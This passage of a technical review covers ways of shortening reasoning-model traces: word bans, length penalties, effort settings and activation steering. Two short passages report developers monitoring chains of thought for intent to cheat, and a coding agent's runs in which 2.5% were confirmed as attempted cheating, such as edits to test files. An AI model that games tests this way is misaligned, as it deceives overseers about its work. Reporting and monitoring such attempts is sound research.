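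Early exit stops the trace at the point of agreement. When Liu and colleagues tried this on OlympiadBench with a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 56.4% for the full trace. The model evidently still corrects many answers after they first seem stable. Instead, suppressing the three words from the point of agreement onward cut the remaining tokens by 19.9%, with accuracy close to that of the full trace.

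Across five benchmarks, the hard version of CALM cut the same model's average length by 25.0%, to 6,192 tokens, and accuracy rose from 64.6% to 65.7%. DEER, the early-exit method based on the model's confidence in a trial answer, used 6,653 tokens and scored 64.5%. CALM did better on both measures, although it bases its decision only on text. On AIME 2025, where NoWait had lowered this model's accuracy by nearly nine points, the hard version raised it by more than five. The benchmark is small and the two studies ran the model differently, so the gain means little on its own. But the result suggests that NoWait's losses came from its long list or from banning words before the model had found an answer, and not simply from the absence of "Wait".

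*Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache* (2026) adjusts the penalty at each step according to a reward score for the previous one. A low score brings no penalty, so hesitation words are not suppressed after a weak step. A middling score brings half the penalty, and a high score brings the full penalty.

### Quantized models and a test with other words

Unlike most of these studies, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) checks whether suppressing some other set of words would work as well. The paper studies quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Reducing a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model to 3 bits with a method called AWQ lowered its accuracy on MATH500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its average trace from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 139 of its 265 errors, the quantized model had reached the right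 answer but failed to commit to it.

Lotfi and colleagues compared the output probabilities of the quantized and original models on identical text. The probabilities differed most where the quantized model wrote words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least on digits and mathematical symbols. They then chose 50 hesitation words by hand and subtracted a fixed penalty λ from their logits, trying eight values between 0.5 and 4. The output probabilities helped diagnose the problem, but the penalty does not use them. The list includes many of the words that Wang and colleagues had already found by counting.

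They tested the penalty on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with six quantization settings and five benchmarks, and repeated the tests with three other lists of 50 tokens.

| Tokens penalized | Trace length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation words | 12–23% shorter | Same or slightly higher |
| Random tokens | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Tokens on which the two models differ most | Shorter at low λ | Falls at high λ |
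| Tokens on which they differ least | Up to 41% longer | Up to 9.5% lower |

Raising the logits of the hesitation words lengthened traces by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34%. This is good evidence that these words influence trace length in both directions.

The control lists have weaknesses. The random list contains tokens such as "goalie" and "REUTERS", which a model would hardly ever write in a mathematics problem, so penalizing them could have had little effect. The list of tokens on which the models differ least includes the marker that closes the thinking, the end-of-text token and "boxed", which introduces the final answer. Penalizing these makes it harder for the model to stop, so longer traces are to be expected. A better test would have used words as common as the hesitation words but unrelated to hesitation or stopping.

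With λ tuned separately for each setting, the penalty shortened the traces of five heavily quantized models by 4.1% to 28.0%, and those of the same models at full precision by 5.6% to 10.0%. Lotfi and colleagues picked the λ with the best accuracy on the test problems, so the reported accuracy gains of up to 6.2 points are probably too high. The savings might have been larger with a fuller list of tokens. Every token on the printed list starts with a space, but the version of "Wait" that opens a new paragraph usually does not, so a penalty on only the listed tokens would miss many of the places where reflection steps begin.

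None of these methods needs activations to decide what to suppress. The ban by Ding and colleagues, the penalty by Lotfi and colleagues, and NoWait use no signal from the running model beyond the logits they change. CALM uses the text of trial answers, and the self-affirmation rule uses output probabilities.

### Rewording

The main weakness of all these methods is that a model can reflect without using the listed words. Liu, Shen and colleagues give an example in which a model counts the ways to arrange three maths books and five English books on a shelf, keeping each subject together. They generated four continuations from each of two places where the model had written "Wait". At the first place, the model reflects in all four continuations, including one that starts "Let me double-check" and one that starts "Just to make sure". At the second, it goes straight on with the calculation in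 three of the four. Banning "Wait" would probably shorten the trace only at the second place.

That example also shows the danger of skipping a check. The three continuations that skip it reach 4,320, but the right answer is 1,440 (2 orders for the blocks, times 6 for the maths books, times 120 for the English books). Liu and colleagues use this second place to illustrate redundant reflection, but a sound check there would have caught the error.

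They acknowledge that a suppressed reflection can return through other likely words, and regard this as a safeguard because the model can still reflect where it has a strong tendency to do so. Wang and colleagues describe something similar in Qwen3-32B. On an AMC problem with two equations, the model without the ban derives essentially the same algebra five times. With the ban, it avoids this repetition but still performs a useful check in different words, discarding an invalid root and testing its solution in both equations.

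Other substitutions replace words unrelated to reflection. In one NoWait trace, QvQ-72B is answering a question about a video of a pendulum. In the middle of English sentences, it writes the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish word for "other". All three English words are on the banned list, though none expresses doubt here. A list this broad interferes with ordinary prose, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

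The shortened pendulum trace takes 445 tokens, compared with 2,119 for the original. The original works through the conservation of energy, while the short trace describes the video and picks the right option out of five without explaining what happens to the energy. Wang and colleagues present the short trace as more direct reasoning because it uses fewer tokens, but its correct answer does not prove that the missing text was redundant.

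A list drawn from one model can also fail on another. Kou and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B writes "wait" only 0.2 times per thousand tokens, compared with 98 times for "but" and 28 times for "perhaps". NoWait's list includes "but" and leaves out "perhaps".

### Is reflection needed?

A model that keeps its accuracy when "Wait" is banned did not need the word, but it may still have needed the reflection and expressed it in other words. Testing this would require identifying the remaining reflection by meaning, because a keyword count falls automatically when the keywords are banned. Lotfi and colleagues come closest to such a test. They had GPT-5 sort the 3-bit model's errors, and the cases in which the model found the right answer but did not commit to it fell from 139 to 58 under the penalty. Suppression therefore changed the model's behavior as well as its vocabulary.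 The traces would also hardly have become shorter if models had reworded every reflection in full.

A loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the ban may have removed a check that the model needed or pushed it into unfamiliar phrasing that made its other steps worse. The foreign words in the pendulum trace make the second explanation plausible for NoWait. CALM provides better evidence that the model needed some reasoning after the first agreement, though it did not need to introduce that reasoning with "Wait". Stopping at the first agreement lowered accuracy on OlympiadBench by 10.4 points, while continuing without the three words lowered it very little.

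Training histories also suggest that models don't need the word "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models that rarely wrote it. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Part of that rise comes from a prompt format that suited the untrained model badly, but the final score is still high. Other openings, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace "wait".

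By contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces picked up "wait" from their training data. Training a model without the word is different from banning it in a model that already uses it, so these results can't be used to predict the effect of a ban. They do suggest that developers could avoid much of the hesitant wording by reading the traces and choosing different ones for training.

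## What model developers do as routine

Developers of reasoning models read traces, and several have published counts from them. But most of the shortening their reports describe comes from a training reward that falls as a response gets longer. Such a reward needs only a token count and a check on whether the answer is right. The same kind of reward produces effort settings, which let a customer choose how long a model thinks. A few research groups also label the steps of a trace and vary the penalty by type of step. In the one direct comparison described below, this saved about 3% more tokens.

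### Counting words during training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek merged suggestions from three experts into a list of ten words that signal reflection, including "wait", "but", "verify" and "mistake". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

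DeepSeek concludes that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages, but part of the rise in reflective words may come from longer responses. Kou and colleagues point out that DeepSeek did not adjust its counts for length, and responses grew steadily throughout training. At step 8,200, close to the point where the use of "wait" rose sharply, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and response length jumped. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the base model already wrote "aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, and that more reflection in R1-Zero did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

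Other teams keep similar counts. According to Kou and colleagues, the released code of Open-Reasoner-Zero searches for five reflection patterns, and SimpleRL-Zoo uses seven keywords and a judging model. *SRPO* (2025) tracks separate lists for rechecking, hesitation and exploration, and reports that reflection and backtracking increased during training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) counts responses containing "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate". These responses became more common when a small model trained on a single problem, but slightly less common when it trained on about 1,200 problems, as its responses got shorter.

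These counts describe training, but developers did not use them to change it. When developers report acting on what they read in traces, they were usually looking for something other than waste. DeepSeek noticed that traces mixed languages, so it added a reward equal to the share of a trace's words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language consistent, with about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes monitoring the chain of thought for signs that the model intends to cheat on a task, though the company does not train on that signal directly.

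*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter coding agent built at Microsoft Research. The researchers searched the agent's runs for suspicious patterns, such as edits to test files. The search flagged 21.3% of runs, and a panel of judging models confirmed 2.5% as attempted cheating. The researchers also sorted failed runs by cause and found that most came from reasoning errors, such as misreading the request or changing the wrong part of the program.

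Developers often measure efficiency just by counting tokens. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter model, compares five models only on problems that all five solve, so that differences in difficulty don't distort the results. On the shared AIME problems, the new model averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others. The report suggests that the model skips redundant exploratory steps. That may be right, but shorter steps would also lower the token count.

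### A reward that falls with length

Reinforcement learning of this kind generates several responses to the same problem, scores each one, and makes the better ones more likely. DeepSeek trained R1 with a widely used version called GRPO. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If the reward depends only on correctness, a correct answer of 50,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 5,000.

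Kim and colleagues change this with a penalty that applies only to successful runs. If a run uses n tokens and the allowance is N, the reward is:

- 1, if n is at most N
- 1 − α ln(n/N), if n is greater than N

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The count n includes reasoning, ordinary text and tool calls, but not tool output. A failed run receives zero whatever its length, and a run that solves the task but hits a limit on length, turns or time receives 0.5.

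Suppose N is 10,000, α is 0.1, and the model makes four attempts at a task (Kim and colleagues use eight).

| Attempt | Outcome | Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solved | 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| B | Solved | 40,000 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| C | Failed | 5,000 | 0 | −0.99 |
| D | Failed | 60,000 | 0 | −0.99 |

Training makes both correct answers more likely, but it favours the shorter one. The two failures score the same, so the model gets no extra reward for giving up early. Because the penalty is logarithmic, each doubling of length beyond the allowance lowers the score by the same 0.07. A very long correct answer therefore still scores far above a wrong one.

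The penalty behaves differently if all four attempts succeed. Suppose two take 8,000 tokens and two take 40,000. The short answers then get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, so training discourages the long answers even though they are correct. Making α a hundred times smaller would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels α. Kim and colleagues avoid this by discarding every group in which all attempts succeed or all fail, which they check before applying the length penalty.

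They added the penalty in the third of five rounds of training. The agent's traces had been growing from round to round, which made training more expensive, and checkpoints that produced very long traces improved less in later rounds. With the penalty, token use grew less, and they saw no noticeable loss of performance. They based the decision on the length of the traces and did not have to work out which parts were redundant.

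Several other reports describe penalties of the same type. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) deducts reward from a successful run once it exceeds a reference length for the problem by a set tolerance, and the deduction grows up to a fixed maximum. According to the report, this penalty improved generalization and slowed the growth in tokens. *HMPO* (2026) is stricter. It multiplies a correctness score by a brevity score, which is zero for any response that reaches the token budget. A correct answer that reaches the budget gets no reward, the same as a wrong one, whereas attempt B above keeps most of its reward.

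Tasks such as creative writing have no clear line between right and wrong, which makes it harder to restrict a length penalty to successful responses. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) first compute the advantage from a quality score. They then add a bonus to the shorter responses among those whose advantage is already positive, so training never discourages a good response because of its length. When they added an earlier method's length term to the reward itself, 11.7% of advantages changed sign under graded scores, compared with 0.3% under pass-or-fail versions of the same scores. Across two models, their method cut length by about 32% and kept 98% to 102% of the quality gained from training, while two earlier methods kept 68% to 76% at similar lengths. NVIDIA introduced one of those earlier methods in its report on Nemotron 3 Nano,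 so a large company also uses this kind of length control.

### Penalizing wrong answers

A length penalty can teach a model to give short wrong answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested this by training one 1.7-billion-parameter model with 11 different rewards for up to 1,200 steps. They define collapse as a sharp and lasting fall in both trace length and accuracy. All eight set-ups with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed. Of the six that applied the term only to correct answers, or used a simple threshold, one collapsed. The table shows some of the results on MATH500.

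| Length term applies to | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| No answers (step 1,000) | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Correct answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Correct answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Correct answers, plus a weight of 0.01 on wrong ones | 65.8% | 901 |
| All answers equally | 68.0% | 561 |
| Correct answers, with strength adjusted during training | 88.4% | 2,134 |

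Division by the standard deviation is again the cause. Suppose every attempt at a hard problem fails, and the reward subtracts a tiny amount per token. Two failures of 6,000 and 6,600 tokens might score −0.0060 and −0.0066. Their average is −0.0063 and their standard deviation is 0.0003, so their advantages are +1 and −1. A trivial difference in length then affects training as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, both failures score zero and their lengths have no effect.

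Lee and colleagues' formula gives an advantage of exactly 1 for any two different lengths, which doesn't support their claim that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths converge. A constant push towards shorter failures could still cause the collapse if it recurs often enough.

Some of the evidence has a more serious problem. As printed, the reward for the runs with small weights on wrong answers penalizes short failures more than long ones, the opposite of what the explanation requires. The run that penalized all answers equally has the sign the explanation requires, and it also collapsed.

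In the second run, restricting the penalty to correct answers did not fully prevent collapse either. Groups in which every answer is correct have the same weakness as groups in which every answer is wrong, and Kim and colleagues' filter removes both. Lee and colleagues instead adjust the strength of the length term, raising it by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cutting it by 5% when accuracy drops. The resulting model used 62% fewer tokens than the untrained one at nearly the same overall accuracy, but its accuracy on the hardest of the five difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

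### Effort settings

A single penalty gives a model one typical length. To offer customers a choice, developers can vary the penalty during training and tell the model which version applies. DeepSeek describes this in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). A line at the start of the prompt states an effort level b between 1 and 100, and the reward loses an amount that depends on it:

- penalty = min(C, k(b) × ℓ/L)
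- k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b₀)/τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, C is the maximum penalty, and b₀ is the lowest effort level used in training. The constant k₀ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and τ controls how quickly it weakens as effort rises.

Suppose L is 10,000 tokens, k₀ is 0.2, b₀ is 50, τ is 25, and C is too high to matter. A trace of 20,000 tokens then loses 0.40 at effort 50, 0.15 at effort 75 and 0.05 at effort 100. This strongly favors stopping early at low effort, while at maximum effort almost any improvement in accuracy is worth the extra tokens. DeepSeek compares responses only with others at the same effort level. It sells these three levels as "low", "high" and "max".

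Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, and the solve rate on the coding benchmark DeepSWE from 66.0% to 74.2%. This took about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Most of the improvement came by an effort of 60–80, while the final step to 100 made coding runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little gain. An effort setting therefore mostly lets users trade accuracy for tokens and does not by itself reduce the tokens needed for a given accuracy.

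Reinforcement learning as a whole can improve the scores a model reaches with a given number of tokens. Reflection trained Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, with an effort input and a linear length penalty. The effort level sets a token budget, and a run that exhausts the budget gets no credit for correctness. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, the trained model solved more DeepSWE tasks at similar lengths and needed fewer tokens for similar scores. The training also taught it to solve harder tasks, so the length penalty can't account for all of the improvement.

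Both companies also apply the penalty to failed responses, which experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest is risky. Yet DeepSeek's accuracy rises smoothly with effort, and Beam's median response length varied by at most a third within each phase of training. Training details may explain the difference. DeepSeek describes subtracting the group average but does not mention dividing by the standard deviation, and without that division tiny differences in length are not magnified. Reflection filtered out tasks that its model nearly always failed, which makes groups of failures rarer. Penalizing the length of wrong answers thus seems dangerous when rewards are divided by the standard deviation, and perhaps mainly in small models.

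Effort settings are less predictable for users than these reports might suggest. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two models and found that high effort made almost no difference to trace length on arithmetic problems and only a modest difference on logic problems. It suggests that the setting acts as an upper limit and that the model's training determines how much of that limit it uses. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found, across eight models and four benchmarks, that higher effort often solved more tasks overall but sometimes failed tasks that lower effort had solved. It also recommends that providers specify what each level controls, because customers can't see how much reasoning they are paying for.

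These developers do not credit interpretability when they describe length and effort control in their reports. DeepSeek justifies the shape of its penalty with an argument about marginal utility, and it describes its training after the initial stage as standard methods applied to better data. However, a laboratory could use findings about activations to decide what to penalize and then publish only the reward, and its staff could read thousands of traces without mentioning it. Beam and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are open-weight models with long technical reports, and they are a poor guide to what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their closed models. *ORBIT* (2026) notes that even the controls differ, since Anthropic offers token budgets and OpenAI offers named levels.

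So the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that laboratories do not use interpretability for this purpose. The published reward formulas are better evidence that they do not need it, because the formulas include only correctness, length and the requested effort. How much credit interpretability still deserves depends on what else developers would have tried, which a later section discusses.

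### Rewards that depend on the type of step

A plain length penalty applies equally to useful checks and pointless repetition. Some rewards try to separate the two by having a program read the trace. *MiMo-V2.6* includes a basic version, in which rules flag segments with malformed tool calls or formatting errors, and training gives those segments less credit than the rest of the run. In a more elaborate version, Zhou and colleagues used a judging model to extract the links between steps.

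*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) describes two more methods. In REA-RL, an earlier method, a small model examines the reflections, and the reward protects useful ones while training shortens the trace. The paper's own method builds on DECS, which already tries to penalize only the tokens that come after the necessary reasoning. It sorts passages into reasoning, execution and revision, then reduces the penalty by 10% for passages that only reason and raises it by 10% for passages that repeat an earlier sentence word for word.

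They tried two ways of labelling the passages. One uses a simple text classifier based on words, word pairs and short strings of characters. The other uses changes between adjacent hidden states. The table gives averages over 1,379 questions for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model.

| Reward | What identifies the step | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECS | – | 62.1% | 7,188 |
| DECS with repetition rule only | Text | 61.8% | 7,178 |
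| Full method, hidden-state labels | Activations | 62.1% | 7,106 |
| Full method, text labels | Text | 62.1% | 6,963 |

This is a rare case in which the same group tested a text signal and an internal signal in the same reward. The text signal saved 143 more tokens per response than the internal one. The labelling scheme may account for the difference, because the text classifier can give a passage several labels and the hidden-state classifier only one. Even the text version used only 3.1% fewer tokens than DECS. But its classifier needed only 300 labelled passages to train, and it adds no computation when the finished model runs because it only shapes the reward during training.

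## Shortening reasoning by steering activations

A steering direction is a vector added to a model's activations during generation to make a behavior more or less frequent. To shorten traces, researchers find a direction that separates reflection from ordinary progress, then shift the activations away from reflection. This shift happens before the model produces the next word, so in principle it can reduce reflection however it is phrased, whether as "Wait" or "Let me double-check". Published methods cut token use by between about 10% and two thirds. Accuracy mostly holds on school mathematics but falls on competition problems, where a fixed direction seems to remove useful checks along with useless ones.

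### Building a direction from two averages

SEAL starts from the keyword labels described earlier, which sort steps into execution, reflection and transition. Chen and colleagues turn the labels into a direction as follows:

1. Let the model solve 1,000 problems from the MATH training set, and label the steps of its traces.
2. Record the activation at the blank line that separates one step from the next, at one chosen layer.
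3. Average these activations over all execution steps to get H_E, and over all reflection and transition steps to get H_RT.
4. Subtract the second average from the first: S = H_E − H_RT.

Whenever the model writes a blank line, the software replaces the activation H at that position with H + αS, where the constant α sets the strength and is 1 by default. The blank line is a natural place to intervene because the network uses the activation there to choose the first word of the next step.

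In a two-dimensional example, suppose three execution steps have the activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), which average (4, 1). Three reflection or transition steps have (0, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 4), which average (1, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction S = (3, −2). The model then finishes a step with the activation (1.5, 2.5), close to the reflection and transition average. Suppose also that only "So" or "Wait" can follow, and that the two numbers in the activation are their respective logits.

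| α | Activation after steering | Probability of "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0, 3.5) | 97% |
| 0 | (1.5, 2.5) | 73% |
| 0.5 | (3, 1.5) | 18% |
| 1 | (4.5, 0.5) | 2% |

In a real network, the effect on each word is less direct because later layers process the vector before the model computes its logits. Chen and colleagues add the vector at layer 20 of their two smaller models. They chose a fairly late layer because the step types overlap in the early layers. At layer 20 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, execution steps barely overlap with the other two types, while reflection and transition steps lie close together.

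With SEAL, this model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 67.0% to 78.0%, while its average output length fell by 30%, from 4,526 tokens to 3,154. The 11-point gain depends heavily on how tokens are chosen. In that test the model always chose the most likely token, which can make a small model repeat itself endlessly, and steering helps it stop. When the model sampled its tokens in the usual way, accuracy rose only from 79.9% to 81.6%, but output length still fell by 26%. With sampling, SEAL also shortened the output of a 7-billion-parameter model by 19% and that of QwQ-32B by 13%, and accuracy rose by about 1.5 points in both.

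The effect of steering depends on its direction, not just on disturbing the network. When Chen and colleagues steered the 7-billion-parameter model away from execution steps instead, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 85.8% to 65.0%. They also found that removing as much reflection as possible did not always give the best accuracy. Adding the vector takes almost no time, so on a sample of 50 problems the time per answer fell by 33% to 38%, roughly as much as the number of tokens did.

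### Steering only between steps

ReflCtrl, by Yan and colleagues, subtracts in the opposite order. Its direction is the average activation at the start of reflection steps minus the average at the start of all other steps, so a negative strength λ suppresses reflection. Yan and colleagues use GSM8K traces to compute a separate direction for each layer, and they steer all layers except the first six and the last six.

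Earlier work on steering usually added the vector at every token. ReflCtrl adds it only at the start of each step, which may mean 10 to 20 positions in a trace of 2,000 tokens. SEAL also steers at only a few positions, but Yan and colleagues tested the effect of this restriction. On GSM8K, steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at every token clearly lowered accuracy at strengths below −0.2 or above +0.3. Steering only at the start of steps kept accuracy close to normal at much greater strengths, and gave higher accuracy for the same number of tokens.

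They explain that a shift at every position compounds because later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes a geometric account, in which a model's activations normally stay near a small region of the space and its abilities degrade as steering pushes them out of it. Steering between steps seems to avoid most of this accumulation. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) used a related method that steers at paragraph breaks, and reran 789 steered answers with and without the steering. Earlier vectors hardly affected later tokens, since 99.1% of the probabilities changed by less than 20%.

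The next table shows how ReflCtrl's effect changes with steering strength. Each cell gives the change in tokens and then the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen and the Llama are distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Benchmark | λ = −0.96 | λ = −0.48 | λ = +0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | −32.4%, −0.14 | −21.9%, 0.00 | +51.6%, −0.06 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | −20.9%, −0.34 | −14.1%, −0.48 | +32.8%, +0.02 |
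| Qwen 14B | GSM8K | −43.2%, −0.08 | −33.1%, 0.00 | +184.7%, −0.31 |
| Qwen 14B | MATH500 | −32.2%, −2.22 | −23.5%, −1.26 | +74.6%, +0.42 |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | −48.5%, −1.75 | −35.3%, −0.63 | +124.2%, +0.16 |
| Llama 8B | MATH500 | −31.6%, −3.84 | −21.9%, −1.52 | +50.4%, +0.92 |

QwQ-32B loses almost no accuracy at any suppression strength, while the Llama model loses nearly four points on MATH500. Yan and colleagues conclude that reflection is more redundant in stronger models. Results from three distilled Qwen models support this on GSM8K, where the strongest suppression lowers accuracy by 1.57 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.89 at 7 billion and 0.08 at 14 billion. But GSM8K is easy for the larger models, so any harm is less likely to show. On MATH500, the 14-billion-parameter model loses over two points.

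Steering also removed a lot of text that was not labeled as reflection. On GSM8K, it cut the 7-billion-parameter model's reflection tokens from 492 to 120 per problem and its other tokens from 997 to 660. Nearly half of the reduction came from steps that the keyword rule counts as ordinary reasoning. Some of these were probably calculations that follow a "Wait", which the rule does not label as reflection. The model may also have become terser in general, in which case "reflection direction" is too narrow a name.

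### Directions for concise writing

Other methods target length or wordiness without labeling steps. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, took 50 problems and paired the model's own wordy solution to each with a terse, mostly symbolic one by GPT-4o. They ran both versions through the model, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and averaged the terse-minus-wordy differences to get a steering direction. Since different models wrote the two versions, this direction may encode authorship as well as length.

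They add this vector at every token, so the strength has to be low. Instead of searching for a good value, they calculate one that keeps the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities below a limit ε, which they set at 0.001. If the logits respond in proportion to the push, the limit is:

- γ = 2√ε / a

Here γ is the strength and a is the distance the logits move per unit of strength. The full formula adds a correction for cases where the logits don't move in proportion to the strength. With ε at 0.001, the logit vector can move at most 0.063, which changes the odds between any two tokens by at most about 9%. Even so, the method cut some traces by more than 60%. Small changes at thousands of tokens can add up, and the formula treats each position separately, so it doesn't limit how steered activations affect later tokens.

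The table compares steering with Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks the model to limit each reasoning step to five words. Each cell gives the accuracy and the number of tokens.

| Model | Benchmark | Unmodified | Chain of Draft | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | MATH500 | 88.8%, 3,984 | 88.2%, 1,852 | 89.0%, 1,543 |
| Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 88.6%, 1,080 | 87.9%, 550 | 88.6%, 536 |
| Llama 8B | MATH500 | 89.2%, 3,554 | 88.8%, 3,028 | 89.2%, 2,353 |
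| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 89.1%, 2,610 | 89.1%, 914 | 89.3%, 850 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 93.8%, 4,508 | 93.8%, 3,400 | 94.2%, 2,222 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5%, 1,530 | 96.2%, 1,116 | 96.4%, 830 |

Steering does best in every row, but its margin varies widely. On GSM8K it saves the 7-billion-parameter model only 14 more tokens than the prompt, which anyone can use. On MATH500 it saves QwQ-32B almost 1,200 more than the prompt. Azizi and colleagues also report that the Llama model ran 2.73 times as fast on MATH500, which is hard to reconcile with traces that were only a third shorter. Their comparison with SEAL was not made under equal conditions either, because the SEAL figures match those in its own paper, where the model always took the most likely token.

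An average over a limited number of traces also picks up noise. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) find in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering* that a single direction captures much of the tendency to overthink. According to the survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025), Manifold Steering projects this direction onto the low-dimensional region where overthinking lies, because noise in the other dimensions adds computation and lowers accuracy. In a three-dimensional toy network whose activations vary only in their first two numbers, projection would change a measured direction of (3, −2, 0.4) to (3, −2, 0).

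*Reflection Steering* (2026) also purifies its direction, but it removes part of the component that an activation already has along that direction, up to a limit, instead of adding the same vector every time. Activations with no such component are therefore unchanged. The method cut thinking tokens by an average of 16.9% across three Qwen models and two benchmarks. Accuracy held up best on mathematics, while the results on GPQA-Diamond did not establish that it stayed within one point.

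Both changes keep a fixed direction, which some researchers think is the wrong approach. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) argues that steering a model away from overthinking without a target can make it think too little. FlowSteer, the method in *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, learns to transform the activations of wordy reasoning into those of concise reasoning, so the size and direction of the shift depend on the input.

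### A direction that predicts length

Before a reasoning model begins its trace, its activations already contain some information about how long the trace will be. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a linear probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens from activations at the marker that opens the thinking. On held-out MATH problems, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation above 0.8 in models ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

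This does not yet show that the model plans a length, because difficulty is a possible confound here too. A good reader can often judge difficulty from the question alone. Sheng and colleagues therefore looked for a direction they could manipulate. They subtracted the average activation for MATH problems of difficulty level 1 from the average for each higher level, which gave four vectors. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99 (1 means identical directions). They grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model used.

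Subtracting the average of these vectors during generation shortened the thinking, left the length of the final answer unchanged, and usually lowered accuracy. On the easiest MATH500 problems and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Sheng and colleagues could cut many tokens without losing accuracy. Adding the average vector lengthened the traces and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 1.3 to 5.8 points, depending on the model.

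They also found that subtracting the vector raises the logit of the end-of-thinking token much more than it affects the logits of randomly chosen tokens. So the method works partly by making the model more likely to stop thinking. Anyone who can edit logits could raise that one directly, without studying activations, and it would be useful to know how much of the saving this would reproduce.

### Using steering to write training data

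Steering at run time needs special software around the model. In *S3-CoT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using steering only to generate short traces, then training the same model on them. To find the steering direction, they add requests for long and short reasoning to the same GSM8K questions and average the differences in activations. They steer at several strengths to get traces of different lengths, and keep those with correct answers.

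If no answer key exists, the method keeps only questions for which reasoning traces of different lengths reach the same answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 5,655 of 6,838 questions passed this test, and the shared answer was correct for 99.88% of them. For the weaker LLaMA3-8B, only 517 questions passed. Training starts with traces almost as long as the originals and gradually adds shorter ones, because training on the shortest traces alone cut accuracy substantially.

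With answer checking, the trained 7-billion-parameter model used 16% fewer tokens over four mathematics benchmarks, and its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.3%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 19% fewer and lost 1.6 points. Reinforcement learning with a length reward saved far more tokens. One such method, LASER-DE, cut the 7-billion-parameter model's token use from 6,564 to 2,880 with 80.9% accuracy, while S3-CoT cut it to 5,487. Du and colleagues suspect that LASER-DE's training problems overlapped with the tests, and the gap does narrow on medical questions, though LASER-DE still used about 18% fewer tokens there at nearly the same accuracy. S3-CoT has the advantage of needing much less computing power to train.

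Vitenko separated the effect of steering from that of training on short traces. Training Qwen3-8B on its own shortest correct traces from ordinary sampling reduced token use by 0.2% on 1,000 MATH problems. Training it on its shortest correct steered traces reduced token use by 33.2% and lowered accuracy by 0.85 points. Steering evidently produced a style that ordinary sampling had not. The comparison did not include a prompt asking for brevity, which might also have produced usable short traces.

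### What a direction offers beyond a word list

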